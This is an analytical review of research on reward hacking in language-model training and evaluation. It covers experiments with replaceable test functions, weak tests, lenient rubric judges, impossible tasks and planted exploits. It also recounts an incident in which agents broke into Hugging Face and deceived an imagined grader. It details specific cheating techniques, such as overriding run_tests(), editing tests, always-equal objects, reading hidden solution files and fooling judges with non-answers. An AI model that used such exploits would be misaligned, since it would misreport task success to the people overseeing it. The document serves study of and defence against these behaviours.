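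Models also try exploits that don't work. CAISI found that attempts to cheat were much more common than successes. On SWE-bench Verified, five models edited test files, including o4-mini on eight tasks, but the grader restores those files, so the edits could not have helped. Such attempts can put the hacking rate above zero even where a particular exploit earns nothing, though the rate can also be near zero where every task is open to cheating.

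Flaws can still do harm in training, where even a rare exploit can earn reward many times. It is much less clear how many of the known flaws are exploited this way.

Zhang and colleagues provide one of the few direct checks, though they measured scores rather than cheating. They trained copies of a model on the same 512 tasks, one with the original tests and one with extra tests that caught about a quarter of the known wrong patches. The extra tests lowered the reward on the affected tasks by 13 points during training. Applying them to patches from the model trained without them lowered its reward by about as much. This suggests that the model trained with the extra tests kept writing those wrong patches about as often as the model that was rewarded for them. The two models also did about equally well on new tasks. In this case at least, the wrong patches look like errors the model could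 not avoid, and rewarding them did not noticeably encourage more.

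## Does cheating follow the flaw when the rest is held fixed?

Zhang and colleagues added tests to SWE-Gym tasks, but this hardly changed how often their model wrote wrong patches. In other experiments, changing only the environment or grader had much larger effects.

A repair can lower the hacking rate in two ways, depending on when developers make it. If they make it before training, the exploit earns no reward and the model may never learn it. If they make it after training, the repair blocks the exploit but doesn't change what the model has learned. For example, if developers added a hidden case to the digit-sum grader after training, the lookup program would stop passing, but the model would be just as likely to write it.

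### A test function that the model can replace

In the clearest experiment on this question, from December 2025, researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 992 medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode. The grader ran the model's program and then called a function named run_tests(), which contained the test cases. If the program defined its own run_tests(), that version replaced the grader's. The prompt mentioned the function's name but did not say that the model could replace it. A developer could easily introduce this flaw by loading the tests before running the model's code.

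The researchers trained some models with this loophole open and others on the same problems with it closed. Training lasted 200 steps, and they repeated each version three times. They tested the models on 113 other problems and counted a program as a cheat if it passed its own version of the tests but failed the real ones. The models trained with the loophole cheated in about 79 per cent of attempts. In another 14 per cent, they solved the problem but also replaced the tests. The untrained model and the models trained without the loophole cheated in about 0 per cent of attempts.

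All of these models started from the same weights, so pretraining can't explain the difference between them. Reinforcement learning on programming problems can't explain it either, because the models with the closed loophole were also trained that way. Those models could have cheated in the test but didn't. For this model and this exploit, the flaw in training was necessary for cheating. It isn't necessary for all cheating, since Azarbal and colleagues' model became more likely to cheat after training on honest answers. The comparison also doesn't show why the model cheated, because closing an exploit stops it from earning reward whatever the reason for using it.

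This result comes from one loophole in one small model, so it may not generalize. The researchers chose this loophole partly because the untrained model tried it in only 0.09 per cent of attempts, so there was almost no existing habit for training to build on. They also tried two loopholes in which the prompt displayed the test function and the model could edit it. With those, the untrained model and the model trained without a loophole both cheated some of the time, so closing the loophole in training would not have eliminated cheating.

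The wording of the prompt also affected the hacking rate. With a more detailed explanation of how the test function was supposed to work, training with the same loophole produced a rate of only about 21 per cent. The researchers ran each of these variations only once, so the exact figures are uncertain.

### Closing the loophole most of the way

The same researchers also tested something close to a partial repair, in which they left the loophole open but used a monitor to catch cheats during training. With a perfect monitor and a penalty for each cheat, the hacking rate stayed at about zero. These models solved more problems than the ones trained without the loophole, which surprised the researchers.

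Excluding attempts caught cheating from the training updates worked slightly less well. The hacking rate rose to 0.9 per cent, although no successful cheat contributed to training. The models also replaced the tests more and more often even when they solved the problem properly, presumably because those attempts still earned full reward.

A less accurate monitor could fail badly, and the scoring explains why. A program earned 3 points for passing and 0.5 for correct formatting, and the penalty took away the 3 points when the monitor caught a cheat. If the monitor caught 90 per cent of cheats, the average reward for cheating was:

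0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

An honest program that failed the tests earned 0.5, so on a problem the model couldn't solve, cheating still earned a higher average reward than an honest attempt. In one run with this monitor, cheating rose sharply. The researchers calculate that a penalty of 4 points would have lowered the average reward for cheating to −0.1, but it would also have punished honest programs more heavily whenever the monitor flagged them by mistake.

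Most runs in the study ended either with no cheating or with cheating in 40 to 60 per cent of attempts. This suggests that cheating in this setting increases abruptly rather than in proportion to the flaws, a question that Anthropic's experiment with 80 flawed environments had left open. If large training runs work the same way, repairing half the flawed environments might remove nearly all of the cheating or hardly any.

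### Weak tests with no common exploit

Most of the hackable tasks in Rajan's audit had weak tests, a different flaw from a replaceable test function. Zhang studied the effect of training on weak tests and registered the main analysis in advance. The experiment used 250 of the short MBPP exercises and three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Some runs graded programs with the few original tests, and the others with the much larger extended set.

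The weak tests rewarded wrong programs, mostly on the exercises where Zhang expected it. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per exercise from the untrained model and noted which exercises had weak tests that wrong programs passed. When the main model trained on those exercises, 45.9 per cent of rewarded programs failed the larger set of tests, compared with 2.1 per cent on the remaining exercises.

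However, rewarding these programs did not make them more common. They made up 14.5 per cent of all rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2 per cent in the last, a difference that chance could explain. In about 12 per cent of the groups with any passing program, all the programs that passed would have failed the larger set of tests, so all of the positive advantage went to programs that should not have passed. This had no visible effect either. The untrained models were already producing most of the same wrong outputs.

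On exercises held back from training, the main model did only 0.20 percentage points better after training with the larger set of tests, and a gap of more than 0.75 points is unlikely given the data. Zhang also doubled the training length for two of the models and again found no growth, though the experiment could easily have missed a four-point rise for one of them.

The larger set of tests also had mistakes. Zhang reviewed all 2,821 of the main model's programs that earned reward but failed these tests, and confirmed that 47.6 per cent were wrong. Many of the others were good enough but failed because of a faulty test or a time limit.

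Zhang's result and the loophole experiment seem to conflict, but they involved different kinds of flaw. Replacing run_tests() works on every problem, so each success makes the same trick more likely on the next one. The wrong programs that passed Zhang's weak tests had little in common, so there was no single trick to reinforce. The exercise that let through the most had accepted 55 confirmed wrong programs, all different. Zhang's models were also smaller and may not have been able to work out what the tests missed. A more capable model might learn a general strategy for exploiting weak tests, such as writing the least code that could pass.

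Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* that the kind of flaw matters. They trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 with an otherwise correct grader that made one deliberate type of error, and they varied the error. When the grader rejected correct answers in a particular format, the models learned to avoid that format, so the error only slowed learning, as random mistakes did.

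Consistently accepting certain wrong answers did more damage. When the grader accepted near misses, it was soon accepting almost everything the models wrote. By about step 50, nearly every attempt earned the same reward, so the models had little left to learn from, and their accuracy levelled off below what they could have reached.

Two versions of the grader accepted any answer that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the models began their answers with it and then did the arithmetic, mostly correctly. When the word was "python", they learned to write something that looked like code and then make up its output, and accuracy fell almost to zero. In one example, the answer given for the sum above was about −33, when the correct answer is 79.637.

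The initial error rate did not predict which of these outcomes followed. A grader that accepted wrong answers in a lopsided pattern around the right one caused a collapse, while the symmetrical version, which made strictly more mistakes, caused only a plateau. An audit that only counts hackable tasks would miss this difference, because the effect on training also depends on whether a model can easily learn to exploit the flaws and whether doing so interferes with the real task.

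### Train puzzles with the names changed

The train puzzles of Helff and colleagues do have a common exploit, which is to list the answers instead of finding the rule. The researchers closed it by renaming the trains before checking the answer. A rule such as "A train is eastbound if it carries a red car" still works when train0 becomes t1, but a list that mentions train0 does not.

The researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for about 500 steps, one with the original grader and the other with the renaming grader, and kept everything else the same. They scored both copies' answers with both graders. For the copy trained with the original grader, the two scores rose together until about step 250 and then separated. By the end, they differed by about 3.5 points, out of a maximum reward of 10. For the other copy, the gap stayed near zero throughout.

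Scoring the lists twice makes this good evidence about what the model learned. If the second copy had been writing lists that simply failed, the original grader would have accepted them and a gap would have appeared between the two scores. There was only one run of each kind, but the result agrees with the loophole experiment, even though the model was different and the task didn't involve programming.

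On the same puzzles, the rate also varied among finished models while the flaw stayed the same. GPT-5 mini listed the answers in none of 1,000 puzzles at its lowest reasoning setting, in 32 at the medium setting and in more than 80 at the highest. Olmo 3 32B never did so, while Olmo 3.1 32B, which had longer reinforcement learning in the same set-up, did so in 13 puzzles. More reasoning or more training seems to have made these models better at finding the flaw, or more likely to exploit it once found.

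### Weak and strong judges

Many tasks have no test suite, so developers have another model judge each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a more accurate one, gpt-oss-120b, and kept the other settings the same.

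Three frontier models from different companies served as a reference panel, which never influenced the training. Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit. They then calculated what share of these, weighted by importance, all three panel members rejected:

| Questions | Weak judge in training | Strong judge in training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
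| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, then, most of the model's later apparent gains on medical questions came from satisfying the judge when it was mistaken. This hurt the model's performance on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark. Its score peaked at step 200, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of its improvement. The model trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end of training.

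The panel applied the same standard to both models, so the difference comes from what each learned. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each version only once, but two larger models showed the same rise with the weak judge on medical questions.

The judge's mistakes may explain why wrongly credited criteria grew while Zhang's line stayed flat. The judge gave credit to answers that met only part of a criterion, implied something they should have stated, or were merely on the right topic. A model can exploit that leniency on almost any question. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, but only about a seventh as many.

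Even a perfect judge can only apply the rubric it has. About 90 per cent of the weight in these rubrics was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9 per cent was for being correct or leaving something out. When the models on the panel used the rubric, they preferred the answers of the medical model trained with the strong judge to the original model's on 85.8 per cent of prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 per cent. Training had made the answers more complete but also less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

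The strong judge reduced this problem, cutting the fall in overall quality by more than half in both subjects. But the result shows how a developer could repair a grader, confirm that it now agrees with experts on every criterion, and still reward the wrong behaviour.

Stronger judges can also make cheating harder to detect. In an experiment Gupta and Joshi describe, models trained against judges that reason before grading learned to write answers that also fooled the more trusted judge used to check the results. When cheating appears to fall after a switch to a stronger judge, part of the drop may be because the evaluators miss the same cheating the grader misses. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that their own panel could have this weakness.

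In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi discuss, researchers planted eight biases in judges, and the models exploited only six. The models took longer to exploit biases that had less to do with the task.

### Redesigning an auditor's reward

Sometimes the reward encourages the wrong behaviour, and developers have to replace it. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, describe a case from Anthropic, where they were training Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to act as an auditor that questions other models and looks for hidden bad behaviour.

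The first reward depended on how concerning the auditor's investigation looked. The second was a simple pass-or-fail reward for auditing models with a planted behaviour to discover. Both led to hacking, as auditors learned to manufacture alarming findings or announce conclusions they had not established. With the first reward, some tried to pressure the model they were auditing into a confession.

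Rosu and Wang then had a judge compare two investigations of the same model in the same scenario, which was more robust. One plausible reason is that a judge can be satisfied by a dramatic but unsupported conclusion when it sees only that investigation, but finds it weaker beside one that gathered real evidence. The best version of the auditor came to run controlled experiments, varying the scenario and observing how the model it was investigating responded.

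Training also had to include harmless models, because an auditor trained only on models with hidden problems could always report one without penalty. In the best version, half of the training was on harmless models, and the auditor's score for avoiding false alarms stayed above 99 per cent. Its audit quality reached 72.7, compared with 68.0 for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6.

This case is less tightly controlled than the loophole experiment. The pass-or-fail reward and the comparison both used models with planted behaviours, so switching from the first to the second comes closest to changing only the reward. The final auditor also benefited from the harmless models. Still, the same starting model became either a manipulative or a careful auditor depending on how its developers designed the training, which is hard to explain by the pretrained prior. The experiment doesn't test whether the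 careful auditor would become manipulative again if its reward favoured manipulation.

### Hardening a test for finished models

Fixing a flawed environment after a model has been trained can only remove the opportunity to cheat. Thaman measured the effect of removing it with the Reward Hacking Benchmark, which gives models multi-step tasks such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. Every task can be solved honestly, and most of the shortcuts come from ordinary carelessness in setting up such tests.

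In one task, the model has to extract certain record numbers from a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight steps. OpenAI's o3 noticed a leftover folder containing the grader's list and copied the numbers in two steps. When Thaman removed the folder, o3 did the work honestly.

Thaman combined four such defences: removing unnecessary files, protecting the grader and making it stricter about formats, checking that the model carried out each step, and randomising file names and intermediate results. Each defence alone cut the average hacking rate across the 13 models by 20 to 42 per cent, and all four together cut it from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent. The share of jobs that the models completed correctly fell only from 83.2 to 82.8 per cent, so they evidently hadn't needed the shortcuts for most of the work.

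This is useful for anyone running a test or deploying an agent. But it is almost no evidence of where the cheating came from, since no model can copy a file that isn't there. The weights were the same before and after, and o3 would presumably have used the folder again if someone had put it back. A developer who closes loopholes in its tests but not in its training environments could see the measured rate of cheating fall while its models remain just as likely to cheat when they have the chance.

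### The same flaws with different training or harder work

The benchmark also allows the reverse comparison, which holds the environment fixed and varies the model's training. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero have the same design and pretraining. After pretraining, DeepSeek trained V3 mainly on worked examples, whereas R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning. V3 cheated in 0.6 per cent of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9 per cent. R1-Zero's rate was at least 11 percentage points higher in all four families of tasks, and the confidence intervals for the overall rates are far apart.

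The difference must therefore come from something after pretraining, which is evidence that pretraining alone doesn't decide how much a model cheats. As with Gray Swan's figures, the specific cause is much harder to identify. R1-Zero may have learned to cheat from flawed graders or from training against graders in general, or training on worked examples may have made V3 cheat less. Thaman presents the comparison as observational for this reason.

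In one task, R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a small machine learning model. After reading the checking script, which never opened the model file, it submitted an empty file with invented results. DeepSeek had trained it on mathematical and programming problems, not tasks like this one, so training had probably never rewarded that exploit. R1-Zero therefore seems to have learned something more general than specific exploits. But finding the gap in the script also takes some skill, which reinforcement learning may have improved too.

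Hacking rates can change a lot even when the model and the flaw stay the same. METR reported in 2025 that some models, especially o3, cheated unusually often on RE-Bench, its set of research engineering tasks. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, a software engineer's one-week course project, repeated one of these tasks. o3 cheated in all ten runs with the original prompt, but in only three of ten when the prompt included an extra instruction.

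Models also cheat more on longer tasks. Thaman linked tasks into chains of up to seven steps and found that cheating rose sharply at five steps. The fifth step is the first that the grader checks against data the model can't see, and Thaman suggests that models turn to shortcuts when they can no longer check their own work. Longer chains also give models more chances to cheat, which probably explains part of the rise but is unlikely to explain all of it, because rates levelled off at six and seven steps.

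The harder versions of the benchmark's tasks are a better test, because they keep the same available exploits and make only the honest work more difficult. They have more data, tighter limits and more misleading files, and an honest solution typically takes 23 tool calls instead of 12. Here are the hacking rates for five of the models:

| Model | Standard tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
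| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

All 13 models cheated more on the harder tasks. The increases for the two Claude models are too small to be reliable on their own, but the overall pattern is very unlikely to be due to chance. If flaws alone set the rate of cheating, the rates in these columns should match. A flaw seems to matter more when solving the task honestly takes longer, so two developers with equally flawed graders could see quite different amounts of cheating if one trains on harder problems.

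## What models do when a task cannot be solved honestly

Thaman found that models cheat more when honest work takes longer. An impossible task is flawed in a different way from a task with a weak test, because honest work can never succeed on it, however long the model spends.

When a test is weak, honest programs still earn reward and usually outnumber the cheats. Suppose a model solves a task honestly in 49 per cent of attempts and cheats in 1 per cent, so that one rewarded attempt in 50 is a cheat. If a mistake in the test makes the task impossible, all honest attempts fail and every rewarded attempt is a cheat, even though the model cheats no more often than before.

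A model that reports a faulty test and stops gets zero reward, the same as a model that submits a buggy program. If another attempt in its group cheats successfully, the report has a negative advantage, so training makes the model less likely to report the next faulty test. An impossible task has this effect only if the model can find an exploit. Otherwise, every attempt fails and the model learns nothing from the task.

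Impossible tasks could account for much of the cheating in a training run if models cheat more when honest work fails. Suppose a tenth of the tasks are impossible, and a model cheats successfully in 30 per cent of attempts at those and 1 per cent of attempts at the rest. In 1,000 attempts, it would cheat successfully 30 times on the impossible tasks and 9 times on the others, so the impossible tasks would produce about three quarters of the rewarded cheating. These rates are invented. Gabor and colleagues found a gap of roughly this size, but only nine of their contest problems had tests that rejected valid answers.

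### Tests that contradict the task

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) provides a larger set of impossible tasks, based on 103 hard contest problems from LiveCodeBench and 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4 made two impossible versions of each task by altering its tests. In the "one-off" version, it changed a single expected value, so that, for example, a function that should return 2 had to return 3. In the "conflicting" version, it duplicated a test with a different answer, so that the same input had to give both 2 and 3.

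The models could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times. Their instructions were not to modify the tests and to stop if they found a wrong one. A correct program always fails, so a program that passes must have departed from the task's description or interfered with the tests. Researchers can therefore measure cheating by counting passes, without the hidden tests or judge models that Gabor and colleagues had to compare.

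This depends on the altered tests having no other faults. Zhong and colleagues ran the altered SWE-bench tests on the reference fix and on the unrepaired code, and kept a task only if both failed. But both also fail when the test file doesn't run. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a later study that used the benchmark, left out 54 of 348 one-off tasks and 66 of 348 conflicting ones because the altered files were broken, some so badly that they would not compile. A broken file blocks some of the usual ways to cheat, but it also gives a model a legitimate reason to edit the tests, so these faults could have raised or lowered the measured rates of cheating.

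Passing an altered test does not prove that a model knew it was cheating. One issue asked for a fix to Django's database code, which still used outdated names for two settings. The altered test expected the outdated name to take priority when both names were present. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that did this and said it was for backward compatibility. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether this was an excuse or a misunderstanding. The conflicting tasks leave less room for doubt because their tests require two different answers for the same input, which no reading of the description allows.

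The paper tested eight models, all since superseded by newer ones. GPT-5 cheated on 76 per cent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54 per cent of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9 per cent of the one-off LiveCodeBench problems. Claude Opus 4.1 cheated on 50 per cent of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, and o3 on 49 per cent. More capable models generally cheated more, although Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7.

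Some of the cheats were ingenious. When a test required an error code to equal two different strings, GPT-5 wrote a class whose objects count as equal to any string. Sonnet 3.7 passed another contradictory test by counting the calls to its function and returning a different answer on the second call. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the Claude models and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods.

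### Prompts, test access and a way to stop

Zhong and colleagues also changed the conditions around the impossible tasks. All of these rates are for the conflicting versions:

| Change | Tasks | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict prompt instead of a loose one | LiveCodeBench | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Strict prompt instead of a looser one | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Strict prompt instead of a looser one | SWE-bench | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
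| A way to stop and ask for a human | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| A way to stop and ask for a human | SWE-bench | o3 | 49% | 12% |
| No repeated submissions | SWE-bench | Average of all models | 38% | 33% |

In the loosest prompt, the researchers told models to follow the description, pass all the tests and leave the tests unmodified. When they removed the instruction to pass all the tests, GPT-5 and o3 still cheated more than 85 per cent of the time on the LiveCodeBench problems. The strict prompt, which told models to stop and explain any faulty test, cut o3's rate to 33 per cent and GPT-5's almost to zero, without significantly changing how many of the original problems the models solved.

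On SWE-bench, the same kind of instruction, to stop if a test was wrong, had much less effect at first. The system kept returning failed results and letting the models try again. When the researchers let the models end the run by submitting a set phrase that called for human help, cheating fell sharply for GPT-5 and o3 but much less for Claude Opus 4.1. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues saw a similar split when they told models they could skip a task. For OpenAI's models at least, much of the cheating seems to have come from having no accepted way to give up.

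Developers could offer the same exit in training, but they would probably need to reward the model for taking it. If stopping gets zero reward and a successful cheat gets full reward, training will still favor cheating.

Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating but also lowered performance on the original tasks. Most of the few programs that still passed seem to have been written to handle unexpected tests, so they probably shouldn't count as cheating, even though the rule is to count every pass that way. Letting models read the tests but not change them restored performance on the original tasks. It was also effective at preventing cheating by Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing tests, but it did not stop models from writing special cases to pass specific tests.

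Zhong and colleagues expected models to cheat more on the harder SWE-bench tasks, but found that they cheated less. This does not necessarily contradict Thaman's result, because honest work on an impossible task fails however difficult it is. The difficulty of cheating still varies, and a model may have to understand much of a complicated project before it can get a wrong patch through the tests.

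### The same benchmark with newer models

Recent models still cheat often on impossible tasks. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) tested Claude Opus 5, GLM-5.2, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 on ImpossibleBench and on EvilGenie, a set of contest problems from Gabor and colleagues. Each model cheated on 78 to 100 per cent of the impossible tasks but on at most 2 per cent of the EvilGenie problems.

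Models can cheat on every EvilGenie problem, but they can also solve most of them honestly. The contrast with ImpossibleBench suggests that models are far less likely to take an opportunity to cheat when they can succeed honestly. However, the benchmarks also differ in their problems and instructions, so the difference in cheating may not be due to solvability alone. Changing the prompt cut GPT-5's cheating rate on ImpossibleBench from 92 per cent to 1 per cent, so rates on that benchmark reflect the instructions as well as the model.

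In Vaid's experiments on LiveCodeBench problems from ImpossibleBench, the instructions explicitly banned writing special cases for test inputs and told agents to write "ABORT" and explain if they could not complete the task. Under these rules, GPT-5.6 Luna working alone cheated in only 4 of 60 cases. In a later experiment, Vaid kept the ban but added one sentence saying that the system would label work as accepted if it passed the visible tests. With that sentence, 30 of 68 agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents that worked in teams without it.

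Agents cheated less when told that the test was faulty. When they could see a teammate's accepted cheat, adding a note that the test was known to be wrong cut GPT-4.1's cheating from 86 to 44 per cent and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 61 to 32 per cent. GPT-5.6 Luna's fell only from 95 to 81 per cent. Some of the cheating may therefore come from models assuming that the people in charge want a passing test, but that does not explain the cheating that continued despite the note.

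Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments. Even with an accepted cheat in view, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

Impossible tasks don't always lead to more measured cheating. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gives agents machine learning tasks with tempting shortcuts. In one task, the data has no pattern to learn, so honest predictions can't do better than chance. Judge models classified 16.3 per cent of solutions to this task as reward hacking, compared with 57.1 per cent across all the tasks. The judging rule explains part of the gap. Agents often read the test set answers and used them to choose between their models, but the judges were told not to count this as cheating if the submitted solution didn't contain the leaked answers and still did no better than chance. Agents also may not realise that such a task is impossible, whereas they can easily see that a test has failed.

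### Planted exploits in harder games

ImpossibleBench compares models on tasks that have no honest solution. To see how models behave as honest solutions get harder to find, researchers need tasks of graded difficulty and a reliable way to detect cheating on tasks that models can also solve honestly. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) do this by planting the exploits themselves in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*.

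The researchers put a simulated file system around a text game. They hide a file with the solution in one folder and leave the game's source code, which contains a deliberate bug, elsewhere. All of the model's actions pass through the researchers' software, which records a hack whenever the model reads the solution file or uses the bug, so no person or judge model has to interpret the transcript.

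The difficulty experiment used three games, each with five levels. Wordle, in which the player guesses a five-letter word, allowed six guesses at the easiest level and two at the hardest. The Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs, went from three disks to seven, which raises the minimum number of moves from 7 to 127. The sliding-tile puzzle was scrambled with between 5 and 50 random moves. Five models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5, GPT-5-Codex, Qwen3.6-plus and Claude Sonnet 4.6) each played every game ten times at each level.

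In most combinations of model and game, the hacking rate rose with each increase in difficulty. The games had the same flaws at every level, so the flaws alone can't explain the rise. In one Wordle game with only two guesses, a model noted the limit, read the source code and found that the game completed any guess of fewer than five letters with letters from the secret word. It then planned to guess a single letter.

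Models also hacked less often when the exploit was harder to reach. Roth and colleagues hid the Wordle solution at six levels of difficulty, from a file whose location was in the prompt to an encrypted file deep among decoys. Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi K2.5 always read the file when the prompt gave its location and never read it otherwise. Counting flawed environments would not measure either effect.

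The main weakness of the method is that opening a file is not always cheating. The Wordle prompt did not forbid models from reading other files, and the researchers acknowledge that a model might open one out of curiosity. Their best evidence against this is that, in runs of ten consecutive games, a model that had hacked once nearly always did so again. Explicitly forbidding hacks lowered the hacking rate for all five models but did not bring it to zero.

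The later study of terminal tasks, in which agents do practical computing work through typed commands, tested the effect of difficulty in a more realistic setting. On 89 tasks, it placed the reference solution and the grader's tests in a folder, with a note describing what the folder was for. Models again hacked more on harder tasks, but half of the first hacks happened in the first quarter of the run. If models cheated only after honest work had failed, one would expect more of the first hacks to come late. Some models may judge early that a task will be difficult, or they may look through the available files before they start.

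### Unsolvable tasks in the July 2026 incident

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were working on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. In each task, the agent is given a vulnerability in a program and must use it to obtain a secret code. For an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the programs, the code can't be obtained through that vulnerability. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) conclude in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that impossible tasks drove agents to search widely for ways to cheat. The agents whose search led them to communicate with one another usually had impossible tasks.

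The investigators also had a model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. It labelled 97 as wanting access to the benchmark's scorer or information about it, and 89 as wanting solutions or records of other attempts. Around 60 per cent were mainly interested in the scorer. The investigators did not check these labels in detail, but the focus on the scorer makes sense, since an agent that believes there is no legitimate solution has no reason to look for one.

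The agents believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check that they had used the named vulnerability. OpenAI had no such check, so the agents spent much of their effort deceiving a grader they had imagined. This deception fits the view that training teaches models to serve the grader. It fits less well with a simple determination to finish the task, because an agent that cared only about obtaining the code would have had little reason to disguise its method.

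Most of the agents knew their actions were out of bounds. One acknowledged this and then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another decided that the activity was malicious and refused to take part. A few considered alerting a human, but none did, some because they saw no way to.

The impossible tasks alone do not explain the incident. Wijk and colleagues also mention the tens of thousands of agents running at once, the large budgets that let some run for days, and the agents' ability to share what they found. They did not investigate how training had produced agents that would respond to an impossible task this way.

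### Checking that a task is solvable

After the summer's incidents, Anthropic asked the organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to confirm that every challenge is solvable in principle. It explained that when a target is offline or a task can't be completed, agents often look for other ways to succeed, which makes them more likely to exceed the scope of the test. Anthropic follows the same practice internally.

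One way to check a coding task is to run a known solution through the grader. This would catch the mistyped test in the digit-sum task but miss the SWE-bench task whose tests required the name "get_annotation", because the reference fix used that name and passed. A better check is whether someone who sees only what the model sees can write a solution that passes. Zhang and colleagues applied roughly that standard in their audit of SWE-Gym.

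A task that passes this check can still be too hard for a particular model. When the model rarely succeeds honestly, cheats earn a larger share of the reward, so the training problem returns in a milder form. The check rules out only the extreme case, where no honest solution exists.

### Two readings of cheating on impossible tasks

People who blame the environments can point out that the same four recent models cheated on at least 78 per cent of impossible tasks and almost never on EvilGenie. Those who blame the models' dispositions would reply that an impossible task doesn't force a model to cheat, because the model can fail or report the problem, as Claude Opus 5.5 did every time. On this view, impossible tasks reveal an existing willingness to cheat that doesn't show on solvable ones.

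An impossible task makes cheating the only way to score, but the model's disposition and instructions determine whether it cheats. *The Troy Moment* (2026), which studies agents on impossible tasks, describes persistence after legitimate options run out as a precursor of cheating. Persistence is valuable on hard tasks that have a solution, so a developer could strengthen it for good reasons and see cheating increase only on tasks that have no solution.

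A model's tendency to cheat also varies with the task and context. Of the four recent models, GLM-5.2 cheated least on ImpossibleBench but opened the planted files most often in the terminal tasks. In Vaid's experiments, GPT-4.1 cheated 9 per cent of the time when its team's record contained no accepted cheat and 86 per cent when it contained one. The low rate was evidently not due to an inability to cheat or a firm refusal.

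These results don't show where the willingness came from because nearly all of them, like Gray Swan's figures, come from finished models. Opus 5.5's honesty could come from cleaner environments, from training that rewarded it for reporting faulty tests, or from something earlier.

Researchers could get better evidence by training two copies of one checkpoint on the same coding problems, with the same exploit available to both. One copy would get correct tests throughout, while the other would get tests with a wrong expected value in, say, a tenth of the tasks. Researchers would then test both copies on new problems, some solvable and some not. This experiment would vary whether honest work could earn reward, whereas the one with the replaceable test function varied whether an exploit worked.

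If only the copy trained on some impossible tasks later cheated, the impossible tasks would have caused the difference. If both cheated equally, the exploit would have been enough by itself to cause cheating, and removing impossible tasks would not help much. If neither cheated, the more likely explanation for that model would be its prior or how hard the exploit was to find. Repeating the experiment with different shares of impossible tasks would show whether cheating rises steadily or jumps once the share is high enough.

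Developers could train a third copy on the same impossible tasks but reward it for reporting the contradiction. Users will still give models some impossible tasks that developers can't remove, and a model trained only on solvable tasks may never have been rewarded for stopping. If the third copy cheated less on new impossible tasks than the copy trained only on solvable ones, the best way to fix some of these tasks would be to keep them and change the reward.

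## How a model finds an exploit during training

Training can reinforce an exploit only if the model tries it, so the effect of a flaw depends on how likely the model is to try the exploit and on what happens after the first success.

### The odds of trying an exploit

Suppose a training run includes 2,000 flawed tasks, the same exploit works on all of them, and the model makes 16 attempts at each, or 32,000 in total. If every attempt has the same probability p of using the exploit, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − p)^32,000:

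| Probability per attempt | Expected uses | Chance of at least one use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 32 | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.2 | 96% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.32 | 27% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.032 | 3% |

A developer who sampled 500 attempts before training from any one of the models in the last three rows would probably see no cheating. Yet during training, one of those models would almost certainly try the exploit, and another almost certainly would not.

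A model is also more likely to find an exploit if many tasks share the flaw behind it. If the 2,000 tasks had 20 different flaws, each affecting 100 tasks, an exploit with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would have only 1,600 chances to appear, and the probability that it appeared at least once would be about 15 per cent.

A few successes may not be enough for a model to learn an exploit. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on mathematics problems, with another language model judging its answers. Some judges accept an answer that is only an opening brace or the words "Thought process:". Before training, 19 of the model's 174,760 responses, or about 1 in 9,200, matched one of 14 kinds of such non-answers. In one run against a judge known to accept them, the model gave five such non-answers in 76,800 attempts and never learned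 to exploit the judge.

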